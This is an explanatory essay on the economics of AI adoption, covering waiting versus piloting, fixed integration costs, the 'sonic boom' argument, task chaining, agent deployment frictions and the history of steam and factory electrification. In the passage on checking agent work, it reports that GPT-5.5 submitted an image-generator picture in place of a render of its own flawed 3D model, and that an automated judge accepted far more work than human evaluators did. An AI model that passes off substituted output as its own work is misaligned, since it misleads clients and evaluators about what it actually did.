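A firm can also start with a pilot, a limited trial that lets it learn without committing to a full system. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. He chose the model's numbers for illustration. He works at Omega Venture Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and business software.

The model has two periods. In each, a firm's earnings from AI equal its skill at using AI multiplied by AI's capability. AI's capability is 1 today and will rise by an uncertain amount. The firm starts with a skill of 0.8.

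- Deploying costs 2. The firm earns from AI in both periods, and its skill rises to 1.0 through practice.
- A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing, but raises skill to 1.2.
- Waiting costs nothing and leaves skill at 0.8.

A firm that pilots or waits sees the new AI before it decides whether to pay the 2. A firm that deploys at once gets only part of the later progress, because its system was built around the older AI. If m is today's capability and M is tomorrow's, its system performs in the second period as though AI's capability were

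m + ρ(M − m)

where ρ is the share of later progress that an installed system captures without another round of integration. If an insurer can swap a new AI model into its claims software in an afternoon, ρ is close to 1. If it has to rebuild its controls and retrain its clerks, ρ may be close to 0.

The table applies Tewari's formulas and numbers to three rates of expected progress. Earnings in the second period count for 5% less than earnings today.

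| Expected capability next period | Wait | Pilot | Deploy, ρ = 20% | Deploy, ρ = 80% | ρ at which deploying becomes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.05 | 66% |
| 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 73% |

For example, with an expected capability of 1.8 and ρ at 20%, deploying costs 2 and earns 0.8 in the first period. In the second period the system performs at 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16, which is worth 1.10 today. The net value of deploying is −0.10.

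When expected capability rises from 1.8 to 2.4, deploying at a ρ of 20% gains only 0.11, while the pilot gains 0.61. AI has become more valuable, but committing to today's system has become less attractive relative to the alternatives. The last column does not move steadily in one direction because some progress helps a flexible system, which has more gains to capture, but rapid progress helps the pilot even more.

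The pilot does so well partly because of Tewari's favorable assumption that a firm learns twice as much from it as from full deployment, at 6% of the cost. If the firm learned only as much as it would from deployment, the pilot's value at an expected capability of 1.8 would drop from 0.12 to about −0.05, and a firm with a low ρ would do better to wait. Tewari stresses that a pilot is worth its cost only if the lessons still apply after a change of AI model. An insurer that learns which claims need human judgment, or how to measure errors, can use that knowledge with any system, but it may learn very little from producing an impressive demonstration with this year's chatbot.

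Tewari also finds that greater uncertainty about AI's progress, with the average unchanged, raises the value of waiting and of piloting but not the value of deploying. Firms that have not committed can adopt if the outcome is good and decline if it is bad. The result for deployment assumes that a firm cannot later pay to replace a deployed system, but the insurer in the five-year example can. Suppose the successor system will earn either $1 million or $5 million a year, with equal chances, instead of a certain $3 million. An insurer that adopted now would replace its system only in the good case, and its average total would rise from $9 million to $10 million. Waiting would still yield $10 million on average, since an insurer with no system would adopt the successor in either case. Uncertainty therefore removes this insurer's reason to wait, and it favors delay most clearly for firms that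 can afford to integrate only once.

Telephone companies have had systems with a high ρ. Rosenberg describes a line-sharing technique that let a pair of wires carry 24 or more conversations instead of one. Such improvements often led companies to postpone the next generation of equipment. Office AI could follow the same pattern if software suppliers keep putting better models into products that firms already use. Tewari also cites a finding by Gandhi and colleagues that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after late 2022, but a cut in total investment does not show which AI projects they put off.

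### Fixed costs that small users cannot spread

As the claims intake example showed, a small firm may choose not to adopt AI for a reason unrelated to a successor. For an insurer one tenth the size of the one in the five-year example, today's system would earn $0.1 million a year and the successor $0.3 million. Each would still cost $2 million to integrate, because connecting software and writing controls takes about as much work for 5,000 claims as for 50,000. The insurer would lose $0.8 million if it waited and adopted the successor, and it would also be right not to adopt today's system if it knew that AI would never improve again.

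To break even on the successor over four years, an insurer must be at least one sixth the size of the original one. If the successor costs only $0.2 million to integrate, the minimum falls to one sixtieth. Many firms that were never waiting for a successor could therefore adopt one that needs little integration. If they adopt at the same time as the firms that were waiting, total output could change abruptly.

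The Brookings article on computer vision, the source of the bakery example, defines minimum viable scale as the smallest operation at which a system pays for itself. At the costs the article assumes, a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work, and even a firm with more than a million employees could not justify automating the last 15%.

Those costs are out of date, but the article's account of what happens as costs fall should hold for longer. Some tasks are worth so little to a firm that even a $1,000 system would be unprofitable, while others would justify spending $100 million. Because the values of tasks vary so widely, if costs fell by the same percentage every year, the share of tasks worth automating would rise by only about the same amount each year. This suggests that adoption will be gradual unless integration costs collapse all at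 once.

The problem is much older than AI. David writes that fixed costs and the scale of output affected farmers' decisions about early grain harvesters and, later, gasoline tractors. He also cites Davies's study of British industry, in which innovations spread more slowly where firms typically produced less and where investments took longer to pay back. Rapid obsolescence worsens the problem by raising the scale a firm needs to break even.

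Firms waiting for a better system respond to different changes than firms too small to cover the fixed cost. An announcement that the next system will be delayed by two years could persuade a large insurer to adopt now, but a small insurer would still need a lower price or a system shared across the industry.

### Reasons to move early

A firm that adopts now may learn things that make its next system more productive. In the five-year example, adopting now would match waiting if a year's experience raised the next system's earnings only from $3 million to $3.25 million a year. An improvement of about 8% seems plausible if clerks learn which claims to check and managers learn how to reorganize the work around them.

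But learning favors early adoption only if it carries over to later systems, and some of it ties a firm to the system it already has. Hoppe describes a model by Jovanovic and Lach in which practice lowers production costs, which makes switching less attractive. In another, by Chari and Hopenhayn, each technology requires its own skills, which slows the spread of new technologies. A clerk who knows what mistakes one AI model makes may have to learn the next model's mistakes from scratch.

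Rivals can also shorten the wait. If the insurer would lose more than $1 million of business to a competitor during its year of waiting, it should adopt now. In a model by Fudenberg and Tirole that Hoppe explains, two firms can each adopt a technology whose cost is falling, and the first to adopt gains more. Each tries to adopt slightly before the other, which moves the first adoption earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. McDonald and Siegel's formula gives a rough idea of how much such a threat matters. If a firm should otherwise wait until benefits are twice the cost, a 10% chance each year that the opportunity will vanish lowers that threshold to 1.33 times the cost.

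Rivalry can also delay adoption. If the first firm's experience shows everyone whether the technology works, each firm would rather let another take the risk. In Hoppe's own model, firms race to adopt when success is likely and wait when it is doubtful, and a small change in the odds can switch them from racing to waiting or back. Rivalry may therefore lead insurers to adopt AI sooner for routine claims letters, where most expect it to work, but later for disputed injury claims, where each waits for another to try it first.

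The evidence on rivalry is mixed. Genesove's study of American newspapers, cited by Hoppe, found that where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset presses, which suggests that competition had encouraged adoption. Karshenas and Stoneman, who studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, found that expectations and firm size mattered but saw little evidence that firms adopted early to get ahead of rivals. Golder and Tellis found that almost half of the pioneers in 50 product markets failed and that later entrants did better on average. This result concerns firms selling new products, though, and an insurer that adopts AI for its own paperwork takes a smaller risk.

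The simplest reason not to wait is that some AI products need almost no integration. If an insurer pays for a chatbot by the month and can cancel at any time, C in the formula is close to zero. Subscribing is then worthwhile whenever the chatbot's monthly value exceeds its price, even if a better model will arrive next year. Because the price is per user, a firm with five clerks can afford it almost as easily as one with 5,000.

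The option value of waiting therefore applies mainly to deep integration. An insurer can sensibly give every clerk a chatbot today and still put off rebuilding its claims process around an AI agent. It would then start using AI years before it reached majority use.

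## Models of how gains could arrive abruptly

An insurer that gives every clerk a chatbot but puts off rebuilding its claims process leaves much of AI's potential value unused. If a later AI system could do the claims work without any rebuilding, the insurer might gain most of that value within months, and so might every other firm in the same position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a jump, which he called a "sonic boom," in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

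### The sonic boom argument

The argument has three premises:

- Intermediate systems, which can do part of a job but will soon give way to something better, take a lot of work to put to use. Firms must change their workflows and build infrastructure around them.
- A drop-in remote worker takes little work to put to use.
- The drop-in remote worker arrives before firms have finished integrating the intermediate systems.

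If all three hold, firms go almost directly from using a small part of what AI can do to using most of it. Aschenbrenner called the timing "plausible" and wrote that the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous."

The drop-in remote worker he described would join a company, learn how it operates, message colleagues, use the same software as they do, and work independently for the equivalent of several weeks to finish a project. He thought the models of 2024 were already capable enough for a fair part of many jobs but had three handicaps. They had no knowledge of the company, lost track of a task after the equivalent of a few minutes' thought, and could not operate a computer as a person does. He expected developers to fix all three by about the end of 2027.

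These handicaps also cause much of the integration cost. A firm builds special software connections because the AI can't use the ordinary screens, and it writes long instructions because the AI lacks background on the firm. Fixing the handicaps would make AI both more capable and cheaper to integrate, which is why Aschenbrenner could expect both changes from one product.

### Three generations of AI

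A simple example shows how much each premise matters. Suppose three generations of AI earn each firm that uses them $1 million, $2 million and $4 million over their lifetimes. Each generation replaces the one before, and integration work for one is useless for the next. Firms' integration costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10 million for each of the first two generations, and between $0 and $1 million for the third, the drop-in remote worker. A firm adopts a generation if the earnings from it exceed the cost of integrating it.

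| Generation | Value to each adopter | Range of integration costs | Firms that adopt | Value averaged over all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1m | $0–10m | 10% | $0.1m |
| Second | $2m | $0–10m | 20% | $0.4m |
| Third, cheap to integrate | $4m | $0–1m | 100% | $4.0m |
| Third, costly to integrate | $4m | $0–10m | 40% | $1.6m |

When integration is cheap, the value that firms realize rises tenfold at the last step, while AI's potential only doubles. Net of integration spending, that value rises by an even larger factor, from $0.2 million to $3.5 million.

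If integration stays costly, realized value reaches only $1.6 million. That is four times the value of the second generation, which was four times the value of the first. Value quadruples each time because when AI becomes twice as useful, twice as many firms find it worth having. Growth continues at this fast pace and breaks from it only if integration becomes cheap.

Integration costs need not fall as far as in the example for every firm to adopt the last generation. Cutting the highest cost by 60%, to $4 million, would be enough. But if costs had already fallen that far for the second generation, half of all firms would have adopted it and its realized value would have been $1 million. The last generation would then raise realized value fourfold instead of tenfold.

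Waiting does not produce the jump. If the firms that could profit from the second generation all wait for the third, realized value falls from $0.4 million to zero in the meantime. This makes the later rise larger, but value still reaches only $1.6 million if integration stays costly. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) suggests that when adjustment has fixed costs, businesses may be deciding when to adopt AI rather than whether to. In the costly case, however, 60% of firms do not adopt any of the three generations.

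The size of the jump also depends on how long firms have to catch up. If the second generation remained the best available for many years, software suppliers might make it so easy to install that every firm used it. Realized value would then already be $2 million when the drop-in worker arrived, and would only double. Major new AI capabilities arrive roughly once every three years, according to the discussion in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The discussion also covered how many more AI needs to match people at remote work, with candidates including staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently. If AI needed two more, firms would have about six years at that pace to integrate what they have. But agents have since improved a good deal at both, so the remaining wait could be much shorter.

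### Chains of tasks

Firms could also change abruptly while AI improves smoothly, with no drop-in worker involved. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only what comes out at the end. The economists call such a run a chain. On average, the human time that a chain takes is

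time to check once / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where q₁ to qₙ are AI's chances of getting each step right. Multiplied together, they give the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If it fails, AI starts again and the person checks again. A longer chain spreads one check over more steps, but it fails more often.

Suppose processing a claim takes four steps, and each takes a clerk 10 minutes. Checking the AI's work takes 8 minutes, whether it did one step or a chain of all four. The AI's attempts themselves take no human time, and after any mistake it redoes the whole chain. The table shows the average minutes of human time for chains of different lengths.

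| AI's success rate per step | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Best arrangement | Human minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 20 | 40 | | 40 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 22.2 | 61.7 | Clerk does everything | 40 |
| 70% | 11.4 | 16.3 | 33.3 | Two chains of two | 32.7 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 12.5 | 19.5 | One chain of four | 19.5 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 12.2 | One chain of four | 12.2 |

At a 60% success rate, AI does none of the work. At 70%, it does all the work, even though the clerk would still be quicker on any single step. At 80%, one check at the end is enough.

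The insurer goes from using AI for no steps to using it for all four at a success rate of about 63%, where two chains of two steps take as long as doing the work by hand. It switches to a single chain at about 71%, where both arrangements take 32 minutes. Because the old and new arrangements take equal time at each switch, human time per claim doesn't jump, but it falls faster afterward. Each extra percentage point of success saves about 0.9 minutes just before the second switch and about 1.8 minutes just after it. The number of steps done by AI jumps at the first switch, while claims handled per hour only start to grow faster. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, the gains come only after the switch.

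Integration costs can turn the bend into a jump. If reorganizing the work is worthwhile only when it saves at least 10 minutes per claim, the insurer does not reorganize until AI's success rate reaches about 72%. It then goes straight to one chain of four, and human time drops from 40 minutes to 30 at once.

Demirer and colleagues also work through an example in which wages differ. A job has a quick step that needs an expert and that AI does badly, and a slow, simple step that AI does well. As AI improves, the firm at first uses it only for the simple step, then merges both steps into one chain run by a low-paid worker. When the firm makes this switch, AI gets the expert step right only about one time in five, but not needing the expert saves more than the failed attempts cost. On a scale of AI quality from 0 to 1, the switch occurs at 0.77. Raising quality from 0.67 to 0.77 lowers the total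 cost from 13.0 to about 12.5, and raising it by another 0.1 lowers the cost to 5.3.

These results depend on the model's assumption that the final check catches every mistake and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. If each extra step in the claims example added 4 minutes to the check, the best arrangement at an 80% success rate would take 37.5 minutes instead of 19.5, and almost all the benefit would disappear. The assumption is most reasonable where a finished product is easy to test, such as a set of accounts that must balance, and least reasonable for a decision about who caused a collision, because the checker may have to reread the whole file.

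### Evidence on chaining

The order of tasks matters in this model as well as their number. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take 5 minutes by hand. AI always gets five of them right and nearly always fails at the rest, so a person does those by hand. Each unbroken run of AI steps also takes a person 1 minute to manage and check. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come in a row, it takes 26, because they need only one check. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over a whole block of preparation, while in tutoring similar work comes up in small pieces between the student's questions.

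To test the model, the economists took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from the O*NET database. They used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify which tasks people were doing with AI. No database lists the order in which people do their tasks, so they had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order.

The results fit three predictions. First, tasks done with AI were next to each other more often than in 1,000 random shufflings of the data. Second, among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, those whose suitable tasks were more scattered used AI for fewer of them. A score 0.1 higher on a scatter index from 0 to 1 went with a share of tasks done with AI that was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. Third, a task was more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was. When the economists compared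 tasks of the same kind across occupations, each such neighbor raised the likelihood by 4 to 5 percentage points, while tasks two places away made no difference.

The evidence has several weaknesses. When the economists asked for the order of tasks in ten other ways, two orderings agreed on about 80% of task pairs on average, so the sequences are reasonable guesses and not records of how people actually work. The result for scattered tasks appears only under a broad definition of which tasks suit AI, and the economists found no clear effect under a strict one. The average chain was only 1.45 tasks long, so more than half were single tasks.

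The data also cover only a single point in time. They support the idea that neighboring tasks affect whether people use AI, but testing for sudden reorganization would require following the same firms as AI improves.

### Differences among firms

Even if each firm reorganizes suddenly, the total can change gradually because firms reach the threshold at different times. Suppose insurers' success rates with the same AI are spread evenly over 20 percentage points because some handle messier claims. In the four-step example, the share of insurers using AI then climbs steadily from 0 to 100% as the average success rate rises from about 53% to about 73%.

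How gradual the change is depends on how fast the average success rate rises. At 5 points a year, the change takes four years, and at 20 points a year, it takes one.

Demirer and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the smoothing. Each firm in their model needs its inputs in fixed proportions, yet firms that differ in how well they use AI can add up to an economy with a smooth production function of the kind Barnett used. But they chose the differences among firms to produce this result. They also assumed that all firms have the same expectations about AI and organize their work in the same way before learning how well AI performs for them. The model therefore shows how an economy with a given organization of work can respond smoothly to changes in wages, but not that firms would reorganize at different times.

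This objection weakens the sonic boom argument less than it weakens the chaining model, because a drop-in worker reduces the differences between firms. In the three-generation example, the gap between the easiest and hardest firms shrinks from $10 million to $1 million.

It probably would not shrink that much. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms that hired more remote workers in 2021 and 2022 later adopted more generative AI. In company communications with investors, remote work was associated with spending on data systems, remote access and security, which firms later mentioned in connection with AI. Firms that like new technology would probably adopt both remote work and AI anyway, so the pattern does not prove that one led to the other. Still, an AI agent can work only through a firm's computer systems, so it would fit much more easily into an insurer whose adjusters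 already work from home than into one that keeps its policies on paper.

### Permissions, context, checking and accountability

Like a new employee, an AI agent needs a login, a manager, an explanation of how things work and limits on what it can sign. Critics of the drop-in idea doubt that providing these will be cheap.

Firms that already use agents limit how much they do on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) finds that 68% of deployed agents take fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes. Some agents are allowed only to write up faults for engineers and cannot touch the live system, while others have the same access rights as the person they work for. Developers ranked reliability and related technical performance as their top priority far more often than legal compliance. The agents of late 2026 can work for much longer, but firms that want to let them must replace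 these controls with others.

An agent can need more human review than its accuracy suggests. *READY or Not* (2026) measures how much review a workplace agent needs to reach a required level of reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two systems in that study differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy without help, but people had to review 39.2% of cases with one and 29.6% with the other to reach 76% reliability. A firm therefore needs to know which cases to send to a person as well as how often the agent is right.

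Firms also cannot simply leave the checking to another AI. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of its own misshapen 3D model. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice the substitution.

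Concerns about accountability hold back some firms that could otherwise use AI agents. In *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026), Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners says that firms that might be liable for an agent's actions are stopping the activity altogether. Banks worry about hackers and about having to pay when an agent buys something a customer did not want.

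The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives the most direct reply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He points out that firms hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell in advance who will be good and a bad hire is expensive. A humanlike AI would be easier to hire because it could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start as many more as it liked. He calls the usual talk of slow diffusion "cope" and concludes that slow adoption is a sign of missing abilities.

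Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. A biologist told him that her recent work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of immune cell or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner answered that a model could easily learn this. Patel objected that the lab would need one custom model for its own way of preparing slides, another for the next small task, and so on, while a person learns all these tasks from a few comments.

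Patel's reply works well for permissions and context, since firms already have routines for giving new staff access and explaining how things work. It is weaker for accountability. Copying a vetted agent saves a firm from vetting each copy, but it also copies the agent's mistakes. If a clerk misreads a clause in a policy, some claims are handled wrongly, but if an agent misreads it, every claim involving that clause may be handled wrongly at once. Insurers would want stronger controls against this than they have for new clerks.

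His view also only partly supports the sonic boom model. He expects integration to be cheap once AI can learn like a person, but he expects that ability to improve gradually, and in late 2025 he thought it might take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. If so, integration costs would fall over several generations of AI instead of all at once.

When Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Amodei answered that adoption was fast but not infinitely fast, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. A company with a good AI product still has to do a lot of selling. Anthropic benefits from both rapid adoption and a good explanation for any delay, but Amodei's point applies even to a perfect drop-in worker, because someone at each firm still has to decide what work to give it.

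### Computing capacity, regulation and demand

If every firm wanted drop-in workers in the same year, there might not be enough computers to run them. In the three-generation example, use rises from 20% of firms to 100%. Suppose the last generation needs no more computing per firm than the one before, and capacity doubles each year. Then 20% of firms could use the new system at first, 40% after one year, 80% after two and all of them during the third. Realized value would rise from $0.4 million to $0.8 million when the system arrived, then to $1.6 million, $3.2 million and finally $4 million. An agent that works on a project for weeks probably needs much more computing than its predecessors. If it needed ten times as much, full adoption would take between five and six years.

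In the meantime, high prices would ration the scarce capacity. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast how the price of computing will rise if the leading AI labs outbid everyone else, and how labs are moving capacity from serving customers to research. Both would make a drop-in worker more expensive to run just as it became cheap to integrate.

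Regulation would probably shrink the jump but not eliminate it. Aschenbrenner expected that rules or public choices could easily slow AI's spread in medicine and law. If rules kept 30% of the firms in the example from using the last generation, realized value would still rise from $0.4 million to $2.8 million.

Demand is a more general limit on abrupt gains. An insurer that can suddenly process five times as many claims will not receive five times as many, because its customers will not have more accidents. It gains by cutting costs or moving staff to other work, which takes time. How much the whole economy gains depends on the elasticity of substitution.

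Some customers ask for more work when AI makes it cheaper. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026 with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours of work. These clients are buying human work alongside AI, as one would expect with intermediate systems. A drop-in AI worker could compete for those hours too.

### How close are the agents of late 2026?

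Agents have made uneven progress on the handicaps that Aschenbrenner listed. They can stay on track for far longer than a few minutes, at least on software tasks. They can operate a computer, though the Center for AI Safety says this is still among their weakest skills. They have made the least progress on knowing the company they work for, and they fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its own work.

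When the Remote Labor Index was released, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of its projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. The projects include animation, architecture and product design, so they are harder in some ways than most office paperwork. The agents had a second AI to criticize their drafts and up to 24 hours for each project.

Suppose a project takes a freelancer 10 hours and checking an agent's attempt takes 1 hour. If the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer when it fails, human time averages 1 + 0.975 × 10 = 10.75 hours at the old success rate, more than the 10 hours needed without AI. At the new rate it averages 9.4 hours, a saving of about 6%. Rapid progress on the benchmark has moved agents from slightly harmful to slightly useful for this client. At a success rate of 50%, the average would be 6 hours.

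Making agents work for longer may not be enough to produce a drop-in worker. Longer tasks are harder for AI in METR's tests, but on the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that take people longer. They finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music or trying out a video game, which skilled people do quickly. A drop-in worker would have to cope with whatever comes up in the job, as employers expect a new hire to do.

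The other gap is reliability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an Asterisk debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had seen no sign that more computing alone could make agents reliable. But an agent that succeeded by checking everything three times would convince him, even if it was slow and expensive, because he expected the cost to fall. The second AI that criticizes drafts on the Remote Labor Index is a modest step in that direction, and the Center for AI Safety says it improves the results.

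Programming has come closest so far to having drop-in AI workers. An agent can find most of what it needs to know in the code, and it can catch many of its own mistakes by running tests. Peck reports that AI has clearly changed programming work, while executives elsewhere still talk of redesigning whole workflows. If other occupations reach that stage one at a time, economic gains could arrive in a series of smaller jumps. A consultant told Peck that even in programming, AI has sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

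## The historical record of steam and electric power

Steam engines and electric motors both took decades to raise productivity noticeably, although most factories eventually used them. Economists have long used the two cases as guides to how later technologies, such as computers, will spread.

| | Steam in Britain | Electric power in American factories |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1769, James Watt's patent | 1883, probably the first motor to drive factory machinery |
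| Technical maturity | 1840s, boilers suited to high pressure | 1900s and 1910s, cheaper power and machines built for motors |
| Wide use | 46% of industrial power in 1830, 90% in 1870 | 25% of power for machinery in 1909, 53% in 1919 |
| Largest measured gain | 1850–70 | 1919–29 |

### Steam in Britain

Sixty years after Watt's patent, steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, summed two effects to estimate how much steam engines contributed to British labor productivity growth.

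One effect of steam came from giving each worker more power. Crafts estimated it by multiplying the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the engines' share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but engines earned only 0.1% of national income, so the effect was about 0.004 percentage points a year. The other effect came from steam power getting cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell by £3.9 in 1900 prices. Across 9.7 million horsepower, that saved about £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP, which is roughly 0.05 percentage points a year over the 40 years.

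The table shows the sum of the two effects, in percentage points of labor productivity growth per year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts's figures imply that output per worker across the British economy rose by only about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, so steam's small contribution at its peak was still about a third of the growth. In 1800–30, steam accounted for about a twentieth.

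High-pressure engines made steam power much cheaper. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, began to use high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills found them worthwhile only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The same work took 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 with his engine, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 with the best engines of the early twentieth. In a typical Lancashire mill, a horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13.4 by 1850 and £8 by 1870.

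Crafts's method leaves out spillovers, which are gains elsewhere in the economy that nobody paid the engines' owners for. He argues that these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. Spillovers were probably larger after 1850, so including them would not make the peak earlier.

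Crafts puts the lag after Watt at about 80 years in one version of the study and about 100 in the published version, Crafts (2004). Both figures fit a peak between 1850 and 1870. But much of this time was not an adoption lag as defined earlier, because water power was still cheaper for many users. In the United States, steam became cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s, and by the 1860s it supplied more horsepower. American manufacturers as a group therefore switched fairly soon after steam became the cheaper choice.

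Owners of existing watermills had more reason to keep using them. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites Hornbeck and colleagues, who attribute steam's slow spread to switching costs and to the money owners had already sunk in water power.

### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factories where the first motors were installed. One large steam engine turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.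 When a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

At first, factory owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but the shafts and belts worked as before.

Some owners then adopted group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so a manager could switch off a department that had no work. Factories with group drive typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product. By the cost-share rule, a 25% saving on fuel lowered total costs by 0.75% at most.

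Unit drive put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load. Any savings on power were still minor. The large benefit was that owners could now rearrange the factory:

- They could place machines in the order in which work passed through them, so that workers spent less time carrying materials back and forth.
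- They could run overhead cranes where the shafts had been.
- They could add a new wing without stopping production to rehang shafts.
- When a motor failed, they lost the use of one machine instead of a whole room.

With electric power, the US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports and said that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from people keen enough on electric power to discuss it at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less.

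The table combines Devine's figures for the spread of motors with the productivity figures he gives for manufacturing.

| Decade | Electric share of power for machinery | Change in output per hour | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | Under 5% to 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–19 | 25% to 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–29 | 53% to 78% | +72% | +52% |

Motors spread at a similar pace in all three decades, but productivity rose sharply only in the last one. Devine thinks unit drive did not become the most common arrangement until after the First World War, which would explain the delay. But no one collected comprehensive data on how factories distributed their power, so he inferred this date from engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools.

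David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report an even sharper break in total factor productivity, whose growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.2% a year in 1909–19 to 5.3% a year in 1919–29. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups; the exception was transportation equipment, where it had already been unusually fast in the previous decade. Isolated inventions in a few industries could not have produced such a broad change.

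### What held factories back

The economic historian Paul David made the case of electric power famous. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he compared the computer to the dynamo, which generates electricity, to explain how productivity figures could be disappointing despite rapid innovation.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that were still worth running. The owner of a steam-powered mill had already paid for the engine, the shafts and a building strong enough to hold them. The mill was worth keeping as long as it covered its running costs, while a new electric factory had to save enough to cover the whole cost of construction. Devine reports that few manufacturers would write off equipment early. A shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn line shafts in 1962.

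Power was also expensive or unavailable. In 1891, electricity was usually cheaper than steam for a small workshop but not for a large factory. In 1909, factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Utilities then built large central stations with steam turbines and extended their networks. From about 1914 to 1917, the price of their electricity fell substantially relative to other prices. By 1919, 57% of motor capacity ran on purchased power. Small firms, which couldn't afford their own generators, benefited especially.

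Even a factory with cheap power needed suitable machines and people who knew how to use them. Toolmakers had designed their products for belts and pulleys, and as late as 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for individual motors. Few manufacturers had engineers who could plan an electric factory, and a badly planned conversion brought little gain. The Detroit Edison Company announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge.

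David and Wright later argued that the surge of the 1920s required expensive labor as well as electric motors. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war interrupted it and new laws then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than they had been ten years earlier. Employers hired workers more selectively, kept them longer and had more reason to use their time well.

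### Tests of David's account

National figures can't show whether the factories that electrified were the ones that became more productive. Damron checked this with reports that 714 cotton mills in North Carolina filed with the state between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Damron compared changes in mills that electrified with changes in mills that didn't, so permanent differences in management or location should not affect the result. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%.

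Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This result fits David's argument that old equipment limited the gains, but it is weaker evidence than the before-and-after comparison, because well-managed mills may have been more likely to electrify fully.

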